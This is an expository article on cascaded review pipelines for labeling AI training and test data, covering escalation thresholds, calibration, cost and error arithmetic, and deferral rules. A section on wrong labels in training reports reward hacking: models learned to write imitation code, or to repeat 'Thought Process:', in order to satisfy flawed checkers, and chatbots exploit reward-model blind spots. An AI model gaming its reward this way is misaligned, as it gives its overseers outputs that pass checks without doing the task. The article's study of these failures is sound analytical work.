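# Cascaded review pipelines: how labels for AI systems pass from automated judges to crowd workers to experts

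## What a cascaded review pipeline is

A cascaded review pipeline labels large numbers of items by having a cheap evaluator label most of them and send the doubtful or disputed ones to costlier evaluators. For AI systems, the usual order is an automated judge, then crowd workers, then experts. AI developers use these pipelines to produce data for training and testing their models, and social media companies use them to decide which posts to take down. The pipelines exist because of cost. A developer may want verdicts on a million pairs of chatbot answers, and no developer could afford to have physicians read them all.

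An *item* is anything that needs a judgment, such as a model's answer, a pair of answers or a post. A *tier* is one level of the pipeline, with its own kind of evaluator, cost and accuracy. An *automated judge* is a model that labels or scores items, such as a large language model or a much smaller classifier. *Crowd workers* are people paid to label items, usually through an online platform, without specialist qualifications for them. An *expert* has specialist knowledge of the item's subject or of the labeling policy. The expertise required depends on the task. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recruited 111 physicians to judge medical answers. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026), the expert for German restaurant reviews was a doctoral student who had done that kind of annotation before.

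### One item through three tiers

In an invented example, someone on the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. Answer A, the better one, states in two sentences that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and that a pharmacist can advise on paracetamol instead. Answer B is four friendly paragraphs long and ends with the assurance that a few tablets with food will do no harm.

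The automated judge picks B and gives that label a probability of 0.58. This is its *confidence*, which is meant to express how likely the label is to be right. The operator has set a *threshold* of 0.9, and a pair whose label falls below it moves up a tier, which is called *escalation*. If the confidence had been 0.93, the pair would have become a *kept item*, and B would be recorded in the dataset as the better answer without a human having read either one.

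A tier's *fallback* is the evaluator that receives the items it escalates. Here the fallback is a group of three crowd workers. Two prefer B and one prefers A. The operator accepts only unanimous votes at this tier, so the pair goes to a physician, who picks A.

It was lucky that the three crowd workers split, because they could easily have agreed on B. Participants in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) rated inaccurate AI answers to medical questions about as highly as doctors' answers. The study's chatbots are long out of date, but the weakness it found was in the readers' judgment. Lyu and colleagues found a similar gap between lay and clinical preferences. They had physicians relabel 7,034 pairs of medical answers, most of which had been labeled with ordinary users' preferences, and the physicians' choices matched the users' only 60 to 64% of the time.

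The tiers differ greatly in price, though the available figures come from different tasks, so only their orders of magnitude can be compared. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, a commercial judge that returns label probabilities and no text. JEV cost $0.044 per thousand judgments and typically took 0.15 seconds for each. GPT-6 Astra, the stronger model used as its fallback, cost about $12 per thousand and typically took 1.89 seconds. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers judged how many people the word "they" referred to. A hundred examples cost $40.98 and took them one to two hours. The researchers paid every worker but kept only some workers' answers, which raised the price to $93.33 per hundred usable examples.

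Expert prices vary the most. Lyu and colleagues paid physicians $24 an hour, while *Metric Match* (2026) puts an oncologist's labeling time at up to $500 an hour. Medical doctoral students in *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (2025) took around two minutes to read a question and two answers. At that pace, one comparison costs 80 cents at the lower rate and about $17 at the higher, or roughly 18,000 to 380,000 times the price of a JEV verdict. Experts are also scarce. Donhauser and colleagues wanted expert labels for two versions of their task, but they didn't have enough expert time and had to derive one set from the other.

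### Thresholds, coverage and agreement

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, gave the rule for keeping or escalating an item a formal statement. A judge returns a label *f(x)* for item *x*, together with a confidence *c(x)* between 0 and 1. With a threshold λ, the outcome is

$$
\text{outcome}(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } c(x)\ge\lambda \\ \text{escalate} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
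$$

Raising λ usually makes the kept labels more accurate but lowers *coverage*, the share of items that are labeled rather than escalated or left undecided. Coverage can be measured for a single tier or a whole chain of judges. Jung and colleagues ran a chain of three models, all now obsolete, on real chatbot conversations. The chain labeled 79.1% of the items while agreeing with human raters more than 80% of the time, and the two cheaper models produced 88.1% of those labels. The remaining fifth of the items got no label because there was no human tier after the last model.

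A threshold of 0.9 is meaningful only if the judge has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated confidence matches the actual share of correct labels. Of the labels that a well-calibrated judge gives at 0.9, nine in ten are right. JEV is fairly well calibrated on some material. On three public benchmarks, Li and colleagues found it right on 55.1% of items where its confidence was below 0.6, and on 97.8% of those where it reported complete certainty. On general chatbot responses with no reference text to check against, its average confidence was 0.91, but its labels matched the human ones 53.5% of the time. The same threshold would therefore be useful on the benchmark items but worthless on the chatbot responses.

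Human raters seldom report a probability, so pipelines treat disagreement between raters as the sign of doubt and need a good measure of agreement. For two raters, Cohen's kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of items on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance alone. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

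The correction matters most when one label is rare. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), several annotators checked each section of chatbot answers to medical questions for factual errors. Pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles any number of raters, was only 0.15. Nearly all the agreement was on sections that both annotators judged correct.

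Experts disagree too, and how much depends on the question. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, physicians choosing the better of two answers were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.47. In *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), physicians checked answers against explicit criteria, and the paper reports a weighted kappa of 0.88, which counts near misses as partial agreement. *Adjudication* turns conflicting expert judgments into one recorded outcome. Lyu and colleagues used the simplest form, a majority vote of three.

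### What the labels are for

The physician's choice of A over B is a piece of *preference data*. Developers use thousands of such choices to fit a reward model, a model that assigns each answer a score *r*. The usual formula, which Geng and colleagues start from, sets the probability that A beats B to σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

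A label can also serve directly as the *reward signal*. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a checker marks each answer 1 or 0, usually by comparing it with a reference answer or running a program against tests. Training then makes the answers marked 1 more likely. Where no simple check exists, developers increasingly use a language model as the checker.

*Rubric scores* break a judgment into weighted criteria. A rubric for the warfarin question might give 5 points for warning about bleeding, 3 for pointing to an alternative and 2 for plain language. Answer A would earn 100% and answer B 20%. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), 20 clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics of this sort for clinical notes, and a model then applied them to seven versions of a note-writing system. The model used each rubric to score 70 notes, so a badly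 chosen criterion would have distorted 70 scores.

One kind of label is often used to produce another. Lyu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft rubrics from the physicians' preferences and had physicians correct the drafts. Training a small model on the corrected rubrics raised its score on the hard part of HealthBench, a test built from medical conversations, from 5.2% to 22.9%.

*Test questions* need reference answers, which are also labels. *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese test of recruitment software, had one specialist review every reference label, a colleague take the difficult cases, and another settle disagreements. *Safety labels* mark content as harmful or harmless, or sort it by type of harm. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test for AI tutors, took the majority vote of three workers at one stage and sent the 152 of 3,600 items that had no majority to a senior researcher.

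### Why a wrong label matters more in training

A wrong label in a test set misgrades one question, which becomes a problem when many labels are wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard programming test, are wrong. In training, a wrong label can do damage well beyond the mislabeled item, because training strengthens whatever behavior the label rewarded. Scale (2026), a data-labeling company, gives this as its reason for checking every annotation.

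How far the damage spreads depends on the pattern of the errors, and random errors largely cancel out. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model on preference data after replacing some of the labels with random ones. With a quarter of the labels replaced, the model scored 0.804 on a standard benchmark, close to its result on clean data. With half replaced, it still scored 0.757.

Errors that follow a pattern can do more harm than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with a checker they had deliberately broken in various ways. Flipping rewards at random mostly slowed learning. But when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write imitation computer code with an arbitrary number at the end, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%, according to Gupta and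 Joshi. Accepting any answer containing "Certainly" did less harm, because a model can open with that word and still do the sum. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome, and even a very low rate could lead to total collapse.

The researchers planted these errors in a single task, which they chose because they could always compute the right answer. Similar failures have also occurred with ordinary judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to accept phrases that merely introduce reasoning. After training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Preference data has a similar problem. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that its errors cluster on complex and ambiguous prompts, and that a reward model tends to memorize these errors, leaving blind spots that the chatbot then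 exploits.

This is a problem for a cascade because the wrong labels that survive at the bottom tier are the ones the judge gave with high confidence, and there is little reason to expect those errors to be random. JEV, for instance, was 85.4% accurate in one test when the two answers shared a writing style and 76.6% when the worse answer was more elaborate. If the judge had kept the warfarin pair with B as the preferred answer, along with a few thousand similar pairs, the reward model would have learned to score four friendly paragraphs above a correct warning.

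### Three kinds of pipeline

The warfarin pair went through a *confidence cascade*, which keeps a label if confidence is high and sends it to the next stage if confidence is low, whether the label is A or B, safe or unsafe. Such a pipeline misses *confident errors*, which are wrong labels whose confidence clears the threshold. These can include unsafe items labeled safe and safe items labeled unsafe.

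In a *filter cascade*, each tier discards the items it judges harmless and passes on only the suspicious ones. For example, a classifier might scan a million posts for threats of violence and forward 5,000 to moderators, who forward 200 to a policy specialist. The moderators can clear a joke that the classifier mistook for a threat, but they never see the real threats it discarded as jokes, even those it was unsure about.

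*Grading the Unannotated* (2026) describes a pipeline of this kind for grading candidate pairs in a skill-extraction contest. A language model put each pair through up to four yes-or-no gates, and a second model re-examined only the pairs that had passed the first two. The second model could lower a grade but not raise one. It demoted 6,449 of the 31,557 pairs it reviewed, about a fifth, which suggests that the first model had been too lenient at the upper gates. Pairs that failed either of the first two gates were not re-examined, so the pipeline could not show whether the first model had been too strict there.

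*Serial review* sends every item through every tier. A crowd worker labels the warfarin pair, a senior colleague checks the label, and a physician signs off on it, whether or not anyone had doubts. Lyu and colleagues used serial review for their rubrics. One physician reviewed each draft, another audited the changes, and a rubric passed only when both agreed. About three quarters passed in the first round. A wrong label survives serial review only if every reviewer misses it, but the expert has to read every item. For a million answer pairs, at two minutes each and $24 an hour, one physician's opinion on each pair would cost $800,000.

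How far anyone can trust the final labels therefore depends on which errors the pipeline catches and which never reach anyone able to catch them. Li and colleagues could identify both because they had benchmark labels for all 1,610 pairs in their main trial. Their cascade escalated 31.5% of the pairs, and these contained 85% of JEV's errors. The other 15%, roughly twenty wrong labels, stayed in the dataset with a confidence of 0.9 or more. An escalated error may also go uncorrected, since the fallback may make the same mistake. Evaluators have *correlated errors* when their mistakes coincide more often than they would if the errors were independent. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, GPT-6 was also wrong on 15 of the 75 pairs that JEV got wrong.

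An operator with no answer key sees none of this, and errors go unseen in human tiers in the same way. In Cecil and Freedman, annotators disagreed on 402 sections of chatbot text. A pipeline that escalates only disagreements would have sent those to the experts and accepted the rest. The researchers also ran a GPT-5 judge, which flagged 389 sections that no annotator had marked. Medical experts and fact-checkers then found errors in most of the combined pool, including many that the annotators had missed.

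## The arithmetic of cost and error across tiers

A cascade saves money by letting some wrong labels through unseen, and a short calculation gives the size of both effects. It needs three numbers for each tier *i*: the price *C*ᵢ of judging one item, the share *k*ᵢ of arriving items that the tier keeps, and the share *e*ᵢ of those kept labels that are wrong. The top tier keeps everything it receives. Every item incurs the price of the first tier, and an item that reaches the top has incurred all three, so the expected cost per item is

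$$
C_1+(1-k_1)\,C_2+(1-k_1)(1-k_2)\,C_3 .
$$

Each item gets its final label from exactly one tier, so the expected error rate is an average of the tiers' error rates, weighted by how many items each one settles:

$$
k_1e_1+(1-k_1)\,k_2e_2+(1-k_1)(1-k_2)\,e_3 .
$$

In an invented batch of 100,000 items, the judge labels every item at one cent each and keeps 85% of its labels, of which 4% are wrong. The other 15,000 items go to crowd workers at $1 an item, however many workers look at it. They settle 12,000 and get 12% of those wrong. Experts label the last 3,000 at $50 each and get 5% wrong.

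| Tier | Items received | Cost | Items settled | Wrong labels | Share of all wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated judge | 100,000 | $1,000 | 85,000 | 3,400 | 68% |
| Crowd workers | 15,000 | $15,000 | 12,000 | 1,440 | 29% |
| Experts | 3,000 | $150,000 | 3,000 | 150 | 3% |
| Total | | $166,000 | 100,000 | 4,990 | 100% |

Having experts label every item would cost $5 million, about thirty times as much as the cascade. About 5% of the cascade's labels are wrong. Although the judge, the cheapest tier, has the lowest error rate of the three, it makes most of the errors because it settles 85,000 items. The experts account for 90% of the cascade's cost and 3% of its errors.

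The experts' error rate is also 5%, but only on the 3,000 items that neither of the other tiers could settle. They would presumably do better on ordinary items. Suppose they would mislabel 2% of the items the judge kept and 4% of those the crowd settled. Experts working alone would then make 1,700 + 480 + 150 = 2,330 errors, fewer than half as many as the cascade. Using only experts would cost an extra $4,834,000 and prevent 2,660 errors, or roughly $1,800 per error prevented.

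Whether a cascade is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong label costs. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared cascades of language models with sending every question straight to the large model, Qwen3 235B. The large model alone did better once a mistake cost more than ten cents, provided that delay cost little. With $50 experts as the top tier, a mistake has to cost about 18,000 times as much before the cascade stops being worthwhile.

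### What an escalation buys

Escalating one more item in the example costs $1 for the crowd plus a one-in-five chance of a $50 expert review, or $11 on average, so the total is very sensitive to the judge's coverage. If the judge kept 80% of items instead of 85%, another 5,000 would go to the crowd and the bill would rise by $55,000, or a third.

The benefit of spending the $11 depends on the item. The two human tiers together mislabel 1,590 of their 15,000 items, or 10.6%. If that error rate were the same for every item, escalating one that the judge had a 96% chance of getting right would raise the chance of a wrong label from 4% to 10.6%. The judge therefore has to escalate the items it would otherwise have mislabeled.

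A formula for two-tier cascades, which *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* takes from earlier work by Zellinger and Thomson, separates this skill from the accuracy of the tiers. Let *D* be 1 for an escalated item and 0 for a kept one, and let *J* and *F* be 1 where the judge and the fallback, respectively, are wrong. If *d* is the share of items escalated, and *e*_J and *e*_F are the two error rates over all items, the error rate of the cascade is

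$$
(1-d)\,e_J+d\,e_F-\mathrm{Cov}(D,J)+\mathrm{Cov}(D,F).
$$

The first two terms give the error rate if the judge escalated items at random. The first covariance lowers the error, and it is large when the judge escalates the items it would get wrong. The second covariance is positive, and raises the error, when the escalated items are also unusually hard for the fallback.

If the judge would have mislabeled 40% of the 15,000 items it escalated, its error rate over the whole batch would be 9.4%. The two human tiers can be treated as one fallback with a 10.6% chance of error on any item. Escalating a random 15% of the batch would then leave 9.6% of the labels wrong, slightly more than using the judge alone, while escalating the 15% the judge chose leaves 5% wrong. The whole improvement comes from the first covariance. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* calls that covariance the cascade error reduction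 and treats it as a good guide on its own, because the second is much smaller in practice. That finding was about pairs of language models and may not carry over to human fallbacks.

The covariance depends on the judge's confidence and on where the operator sets the threshold, so the operator can't calculate it from the judge's average accuracy. The confidence is often poorly calibrated. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 672 studies of routing questions among models, and 75% of them reported miscalibration as a problem.

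Escalation also wastes money on items that the next tier gets wrong too. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) therefore trains its escalation rule to identify items where the small model is wrong and the large one is right, rather than all items where the small model has low confidence. The rule uses confidence signals from both models.

Another refinement lets items skip a tier. In *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), a small model can answer an item, pass it to a larger model, or send it straight to a human expert. In the invented example, skipping the crowd would save only $1 on an item that costs $50 anyway, but it would keep the crowd from settling the item wrongly. Unlike the table above, the paper counts errors only on items the models answer, and it treats the share sent to the expert as a separate quantity to minimize.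 If the crowd's answers were counted the same way, the example would have an error rate of 4.84% and a referral rate of 3%, with the experts' 150 mistakes left out.

### When a cascade can beat its top tier

A cascade can be more accurate than its own fallback, and the condition for this is simple to derive. On an escalated item, the cascade's label is the fallback's label, so the two cannot differ. On a kept item where both tiers are right, or both are wrong, they score the same. The only items left are kept ones on which exactly one of the two tiers is right:

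$$
a_{\text{cascade}}-a_{\text{fallback}}
=P(\text{kept, first right, fallback wrong})-P(\text{kept, first wrong, fallback right}),
$$

where *a* stands for accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, derived this in an equivalent form: the share of items kept, multiplied by the first tier's lead over the fallback on those items.

Two of their trials illustrate the identity. In both, JEV was the first tier and Gemini 3.8 Flash the fallback, and an item was one criterion applied to one chatbot answer. On 406 items from HealthBench, JEV kept 270. Of these, JEV was right and Gemini wrong on 18, while Gemini was right and JEV wrong on 10. The cascade therefore got 8 more items right than Gemini alone, a gain of 2.0 percentage points. A split of 18 to 10 could easily be due to chance.

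On 352 items from HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot answers, a low threshold let JEV keep 301 and sent the rest to Gemini. Among the kept items, only JEV was right on 27 and only Gemini on 32, so the cascade scored about 1.4 points below Gemini. Among the escalated items, only Gemini was right on 16 and only JEV on 1. Escalation therefore raised the cascade's score above JEV's, but it couldn't raise it above Gemini's, because Gemini gets the same items right when it works alone.

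So no cascade can be more accurate than a fallback that is never wrong. If the first tier gives the same label as the fallback on every item it keeps, the cascade matches the fallback and costs less, which may be all the operator wants. A better fallback usually makes the cascade more accurate but also harder to justify on accuracy alone, since the lower tier has fewer mistakes to avoid. To improve on the fallback's accuracy, the judge must be right on items the fallback would get wrong and confident enough to keep them, so a good average is not enough.

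With three tiers, the same comparison covers every item settled before reaching the experts. The judge and the crowd made 4,840 errors on the 97,000 items they settled, so the cascade beats experts alone only if experts would have made more errors than that on those items. At the error rates assumed earlier, experts would make 2,180, so the cascade's overall error rate is 2.66 percentage points higher. Experts might make more than 4,840 errors if labeling tens of thousands of routine items made them careless.

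An operator can estimate the gap by having experts label a random sample of kept items. Items on which the expert and the judge agree add nothing to the gap, so only the disagreements need another opinion to establish who was right. In the example, a sample of 1,000 items from the judge's tier would cost $50,000 and contain at most about 60 disagreements.

### How misses multiply in a filter

The standard account of how a filter cascade loses items comes from face detection. *Robust Real-time Object Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a detector that scanned small windows at every position and scale of a photograph, very few of which contained a face. A very simple classifier discarded many of the windows, and increasingly complex classifiers checked the rest in stages. A window counted as a face only if it passed every stage.

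If stage *i* passes a share *d*ᵢ of the faces that reach it and a share *f*ᵢ of the other windows, the whole cascade of *K* stages passes

$$
D=\prod_{i=1}^{K} d_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad F=\prod_{i=1}^{K} f_i .
$$

With ten stages that each pass 99% of faces and 30% of everything else, the cascade finds about 90% of faces (0.99¹⁰) and lets through about 0.0006% of the rest (0.3¹⁰). Each stage can let through many non-faces because the other nine also filter them, but it has to pass nearly every face. If each stage passed 95% of faces, only about 60% would get through all ten.

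Misses add up quickly, even with three tiers. Suppose that 100 of the million posts in the earlier example are real threats and that each tier recognizes 90% of the threats it receives. The classifier forwards 90 threats, the moderators forward 81, and the policy specialist confirms about 73, so the three tiers together miss about 27. Even a perfect specialist could confirm only the 81 threats that the moderators forwarded.

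The products are exact only if the operator measures each rate on the items that reach that stage. Viola and Jones point out that later stages get harder material because earlier ones have already removed the obvious non-faces, so later stages raise more false alarms at a given detection rate. Moderators who do well on a random sample of posts may do worse on those a classifier has flagged. Multiplying rates from random samples assumes that the tiers err independently.

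In a filter, the early tiers should be lenient about what they forward. Viola and Jones tuned a first stage to pass essentially every face, though it also passed 40% of other windows. The detector in their conference paper, *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (2001), had 38 stages, and they tested it on about 75 million windows containing 507 faces. It found 76.1% of the faces when they allowed 10 false detections and 93.9% when they allowed 167. Loosening the last stage found some of the additional faces. To find more, they had to remove that stage and loosen the one before it, because the last stage could not recover faces that earlier stages had rejected.

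The expected work is calculated as in a confidence cascade, by weighting each stage's work by the share of windows that reach it. The 38 stages used 6,061 image features in total, but the average window needed only about ten. The average is this low because faces are rare. If half the windows contained a face, at least half would need nearly every stage.

### Approval by all or by any

Economists had studied the same trade-off in firms. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared organizations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every screener approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough. If each of *n* independent screeners approves a given kind of project with probability *p*, a hierarchy approves it with probability *p*ⁿ and a polyarchy with probability 1 − (1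 − *p*)ⁿ.

In this invented example, each screener approves 90% of good items and 20% of bad ones. The last two columns of the table show the number of wrong decisions in a batch of 100 items.

| Rule | Good items approved | Bad items approved | Errors if 50 are good | Errors if 80 are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screener | 90% | 20% | 15 | 12 |
| Both of two approve | 81% | 4% | 11.5 | 16 |
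| Either of two approves | 99% | 36% | 18.5 | 8 |
| At least two of three approve | 97.2% | 10.4% | 6.6 | 4.3 |

Requiring both screeners to approve an item is the better of the two-screener rules when half the items are good, and the worse one when 80% are. But if accepting a bad item does ten times the damage of rejecting a good one, requiring both approvals is better in both batches. An operator who adds a reviewer therefore needs to decide what happens when reviewers disagree, and the best choice depends on roughly how common bad items are and how much damage each kind of mistake does.

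A filter cascade that removes a post only when every tier finds it harmful is a hierarchy with respect to removal. It wrongly removes few posts but misses many harmful ones. Lyu and colleagues also use a hierarchy when they require two physicians to agree on each rubric.

In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) added committees that decide by a set number of votes, and weighed the gain from more evaluation against its cost. In the table, requiring two votes out of three produces fewer errors of both kinds than a single screener. The third vote matters only when the first two differ, so the operator need not always pay for it.

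But the committee's advantage depends on the screeners making independent errors. If all three made the same mistakes, their vote would be no better than one opinion. Viola and Jones tried a majority vote of three similarly trained face detectors. At 10 false detections, the vote found 81.1% of faces, compared with 76.1% for a single detector, but at 167 it did slightly worse than the single detector. They attributed the modest gain to correlated errors.

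### Passing exceptions up

In these models, one or more screeners of similar ability review each project. Designers of a pipeline that ends with physicians also have to decide who should know what. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, showed why it can be efficient for workers to learn the common or easy problems and pass the exceptions to specialists. Finding the right person for each problem in advance takes more effort than letting a worker try first and involving a specialist only when the worker fails.

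A labeling operator can spend money on training crowd workers or on expert review. If better instructions let the crowd workers in the example settle 13,500 of their 15,000 items instead of 12,000, experts would see 1,500 fewer items and the operator would save $75,000. Any training that cost less than that would save money overall. But if the workers still mislabeled 12% of the items they settled, the change would add about 105 errors, because experts would have mislabeled fewer of those 1,500 items.

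Workers in Garicano's model know when they can't solve a problem, but labelers often don't. If the judge and the crowd could recognize the 4,840 items they had mislabeled and pass them up to an expert, the cascade would cost about $245,000 more. If the experts also got 5% of these items wrong, the error rate of the whole batch would fall from 5% to about 0.4%, far below the rate for experts working alone under the earlier assumptions. No judge or crowd can recognize all its mistakes in practice, but the calculation shows how much of a cascade's error comes from labelers failing to recognize when they can't label an item correctly.

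### Learning where cheap labels go wrong

An operator can also find the cheap tier's weak spots by comparing its labels with an expert's. This is one form of *multi-fidelity labeling*, which combines cheap, less accurate labels with expensive, more accurate ones. In *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015) developed a method for training a classifier this way. In their example, the goal is to learn to label medical images as a physician would, using a resident's cheaper labels so that the physician is asked as seldom as possible.

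The method works in rounds:

1. The algorithm keeps track of all the classifiers that still fit the labels well enough. If they all agree on an image, it infers the label and asks no one.
2. From the images on which they disagree, it draws a sample and gets labels from both the resident and the physician.
3. On this sample it trains a second model, the *difference classifier*, to predict where the two people's labels will differ.
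4. For further disputed images, it asks the physician where the difference classifier predicts a difference, and the resident elsewhere. It then narrows the set of classifiers, halves its error target and starts the next round.

The obvious way to train the difference classifier is to minimize its mistakes, and Zhang and Chaudhuri show that this can fail. If it predicts agreement where the resident is in fact wrong, a bad label enters the training data. Such errors fall in the same region every time, so collecting more labels doesn't dilute them, and the final classifier may never approach the best one available. An unnecessary question to the physician only costs money. They therefore put a limit η on the harmful kind of mistake and minimize the number of physician labels within it:

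$$
\min_h\; P\big(h(x)=\text{differ}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\big(h(x)=\text{agree},\;y_{\text{weak}}\neq y_{\text{expert}}\big)\le\eta .
$$

Training the difference classifier only on disputed images keeps double-labeling affordable. If 5% of images are in dispute, the classifier needs about a twentieth of the double-labeled examples it would need for the whole range of images.

The same idea could help a confidence cascade catch its confident errors, because the difference classifier can ignore the judge's confidence. Suppose experts label 2,000 of the 85,000 items the judge kept, for $100,000, and a difference classifier trained on those labels flags 5,000 of the 85,000. If the flagged items contain 2,000 of the 3,400 wrong labels, experts can review them for another $250,000 and leave 250 wrong. The total of $350,000 removes 1,750 errors, at $200 each. Expert review of all 85,000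 would cost about $2,500 for each error removed, on the error rates assumed earlier. The weak point is the training sample, which would contain only about 80 of the judge's mistakes.

Zhang and Chaudhuri's guarantee applies to training classifiers and depends on assumptions that a real pipeline may not meet. The method treats the physician's labels as correct, so it cannot correct a mistake that physicians share. New images must come from the same source as the old ones, and the resident must keep labeling in the same way. An operator who replaced the automated judge with a newer version would have to learn again how its labels differ from the expert's.

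The central assumption is that at least one of the difference classifiers available to the algorithm rarely predicts agreement wrongly and also flags few items. The first condition is easy to meet alone, since a classifier that always predicts a difference never misses one. But that classifier sends every disputed image to the physician, so saving expert labels depends on flagging few items. In one favorable case, with linear boundaries in *d* dimensions and a small region of difference, the main term in the number of expert labels falls by a factor of about √*d*, or ten when *d* is 100.

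The savings disappear in later rounds when the cheap labeler errs mainly on borderline items. Early rounds still benefit because the resident is reliable on clear cases. As the algorithm nears the decision boundary, it predicts that the resident and physician will disagree on almost every item, so it asks the physician nearly as often as it would without the resident. Zhang and Chaudhuri suggest switching to expert labels alone at that stage. This limitation matters for review pipelines because borderline items are often the ones on which a cheap judge needs help.

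Random mistakes are also a problem. If the resident mislabels one image in ten through inattention, nothing in the images shows which labels are wrong, and the method performs worse than it could. Repeating the cheap label and taking a vote would suit that case better. The difference classifier is meant for systematic errors, such as a judge's bias toward long answers.

Chen (2022), in *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler*, objected that the existence of a suitable difference classifier is a strong assumption. Chen's algorithm doesn't use one. It tests the quality of the cheap labels as it runs, so it needs no prior estimate of their accuracy. On a deliberately corrupted set of handwritten digits, it needed far fewer labels to match the accuracy of ordinary training on randomly chosen examples.

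## Deciding when the automated judge should pass an item up

An operator has to decide which items to escalate without knowing which of the judge's labels are wrong. They have only the label and some measure of the judge's confidence in it to decide whether a second opinion is worth paying for.

The usual rule goes back to Chow (1970), who in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* gave the best policy for a recognition system that may decline to classify an item. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the version for a two-tier cascade, where a second evaluator takes the declined items and can be wrong too. The operator should escalate item *x* when

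$$
C \;<\; L\,\big[\,p_F(x)-p_J(x)\,\big],
$$

where *C* is the cost of escalating, *L* is the loss from a wrong label, and *p*_J(*x*) and *p*_F(*x*) are the chances that the judge and the fallback label the item correctly. The difference in brackets is the expected fall in the probability of error.

In the invented batch of 100,000 items, escalating an item cost $11 on average, and the two human tiers mislabeled 10.6% of the items they received. Suppose that this error rate applies to every item, that the judge's confidence equals its chance of being right, and that a wrong label does $100 of damage. The judge labeled the warfarin pair with a confidence of 0.58, so escalation cuts the chance of a wrong label from 42% to 10.6%. That reduction is worth $31.40, which is more than the $11 cost, so the operator should escalate the pair. For an item with a confidence of 0.85, the chance falls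 only from 15% to 10.6%. That is worth $4.40, so the operator should keep the judge's label. The break-even confidence is 1 − 0.106 − 11/100, or about 0.78.

The threshold rises with the cost of a mistake but never exceeds 0.894, because above that confidence the judge is more likely to be right than the people who would check it. If a wrong label costs $1,000, the threshold is 0.883. If it costs only $20, even an item the judge is only 50% confident about isn't worth escalating. Chow's original rule corresponds to a fallback that is never wrong, which would put the threshold in the $100 example at 0.89.

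The judge's confidence can be a poor guide to which items to pass up, because the human tiers' error rates vary from item to item. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a threshold on confidence alone gives the best possible trade-off if the fallback adds most on the items where the judge is least confident. This condition holds when the fallback is equally reliable on every item. It can fail when the fallback is a specialist. A physician, for example, adds a lot on drug interactions but little on contract law, however unsure the judge is about both. The condition also fails on items whose recorded labels are close to random, because the judge has low confidence in them and the fallback does no better.

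Items that people themselves disagree about may be common. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human coders on texts from 14 studies. In the studies where the coders were more consistent, the models' average agreement with a human coder was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. Much of the models' apparent error therefore comes from texts that people also disagree about, and escalating one of those texts may produce a different opinion that is no better than the model's.

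Chow's rule does not require exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with two labels and a penalty for escalating that is one fifth of the penalty for a mistake. The rule keeps a "yes" if its probability is above 0.8, keeps a "no" if the probability of "yes" is below 0.2, and escalates everything in between. It therefore keeps a "yes" whether its probability is 0.88 or 0.96. If the judge's probabilities are wrong in different ways for the two labels, a separate threshold for each label can work better.

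### Where the confidence score comes from

A good confidence score is calibrated, and it also ranks items well, giving wrong labels lower scores than right ones. A common measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right label scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ranking matters more for a cascade. If a score always runs ten points too high, an operator with some labeled items can raise the threshold by ten points, but no threshold helps if right and wrong labels get the same scores.

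The score that needs the least computation is the *label probability*. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, so a judge that has to answer "A" or "B" produces a probability for each in a single call. Access to these probabilities has become less reliable. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic has never offered them for Claude, Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations.

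The operator can instead ask the judge to write its confidence as a number, called its *stated confidence*. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the two are not interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly on the other.

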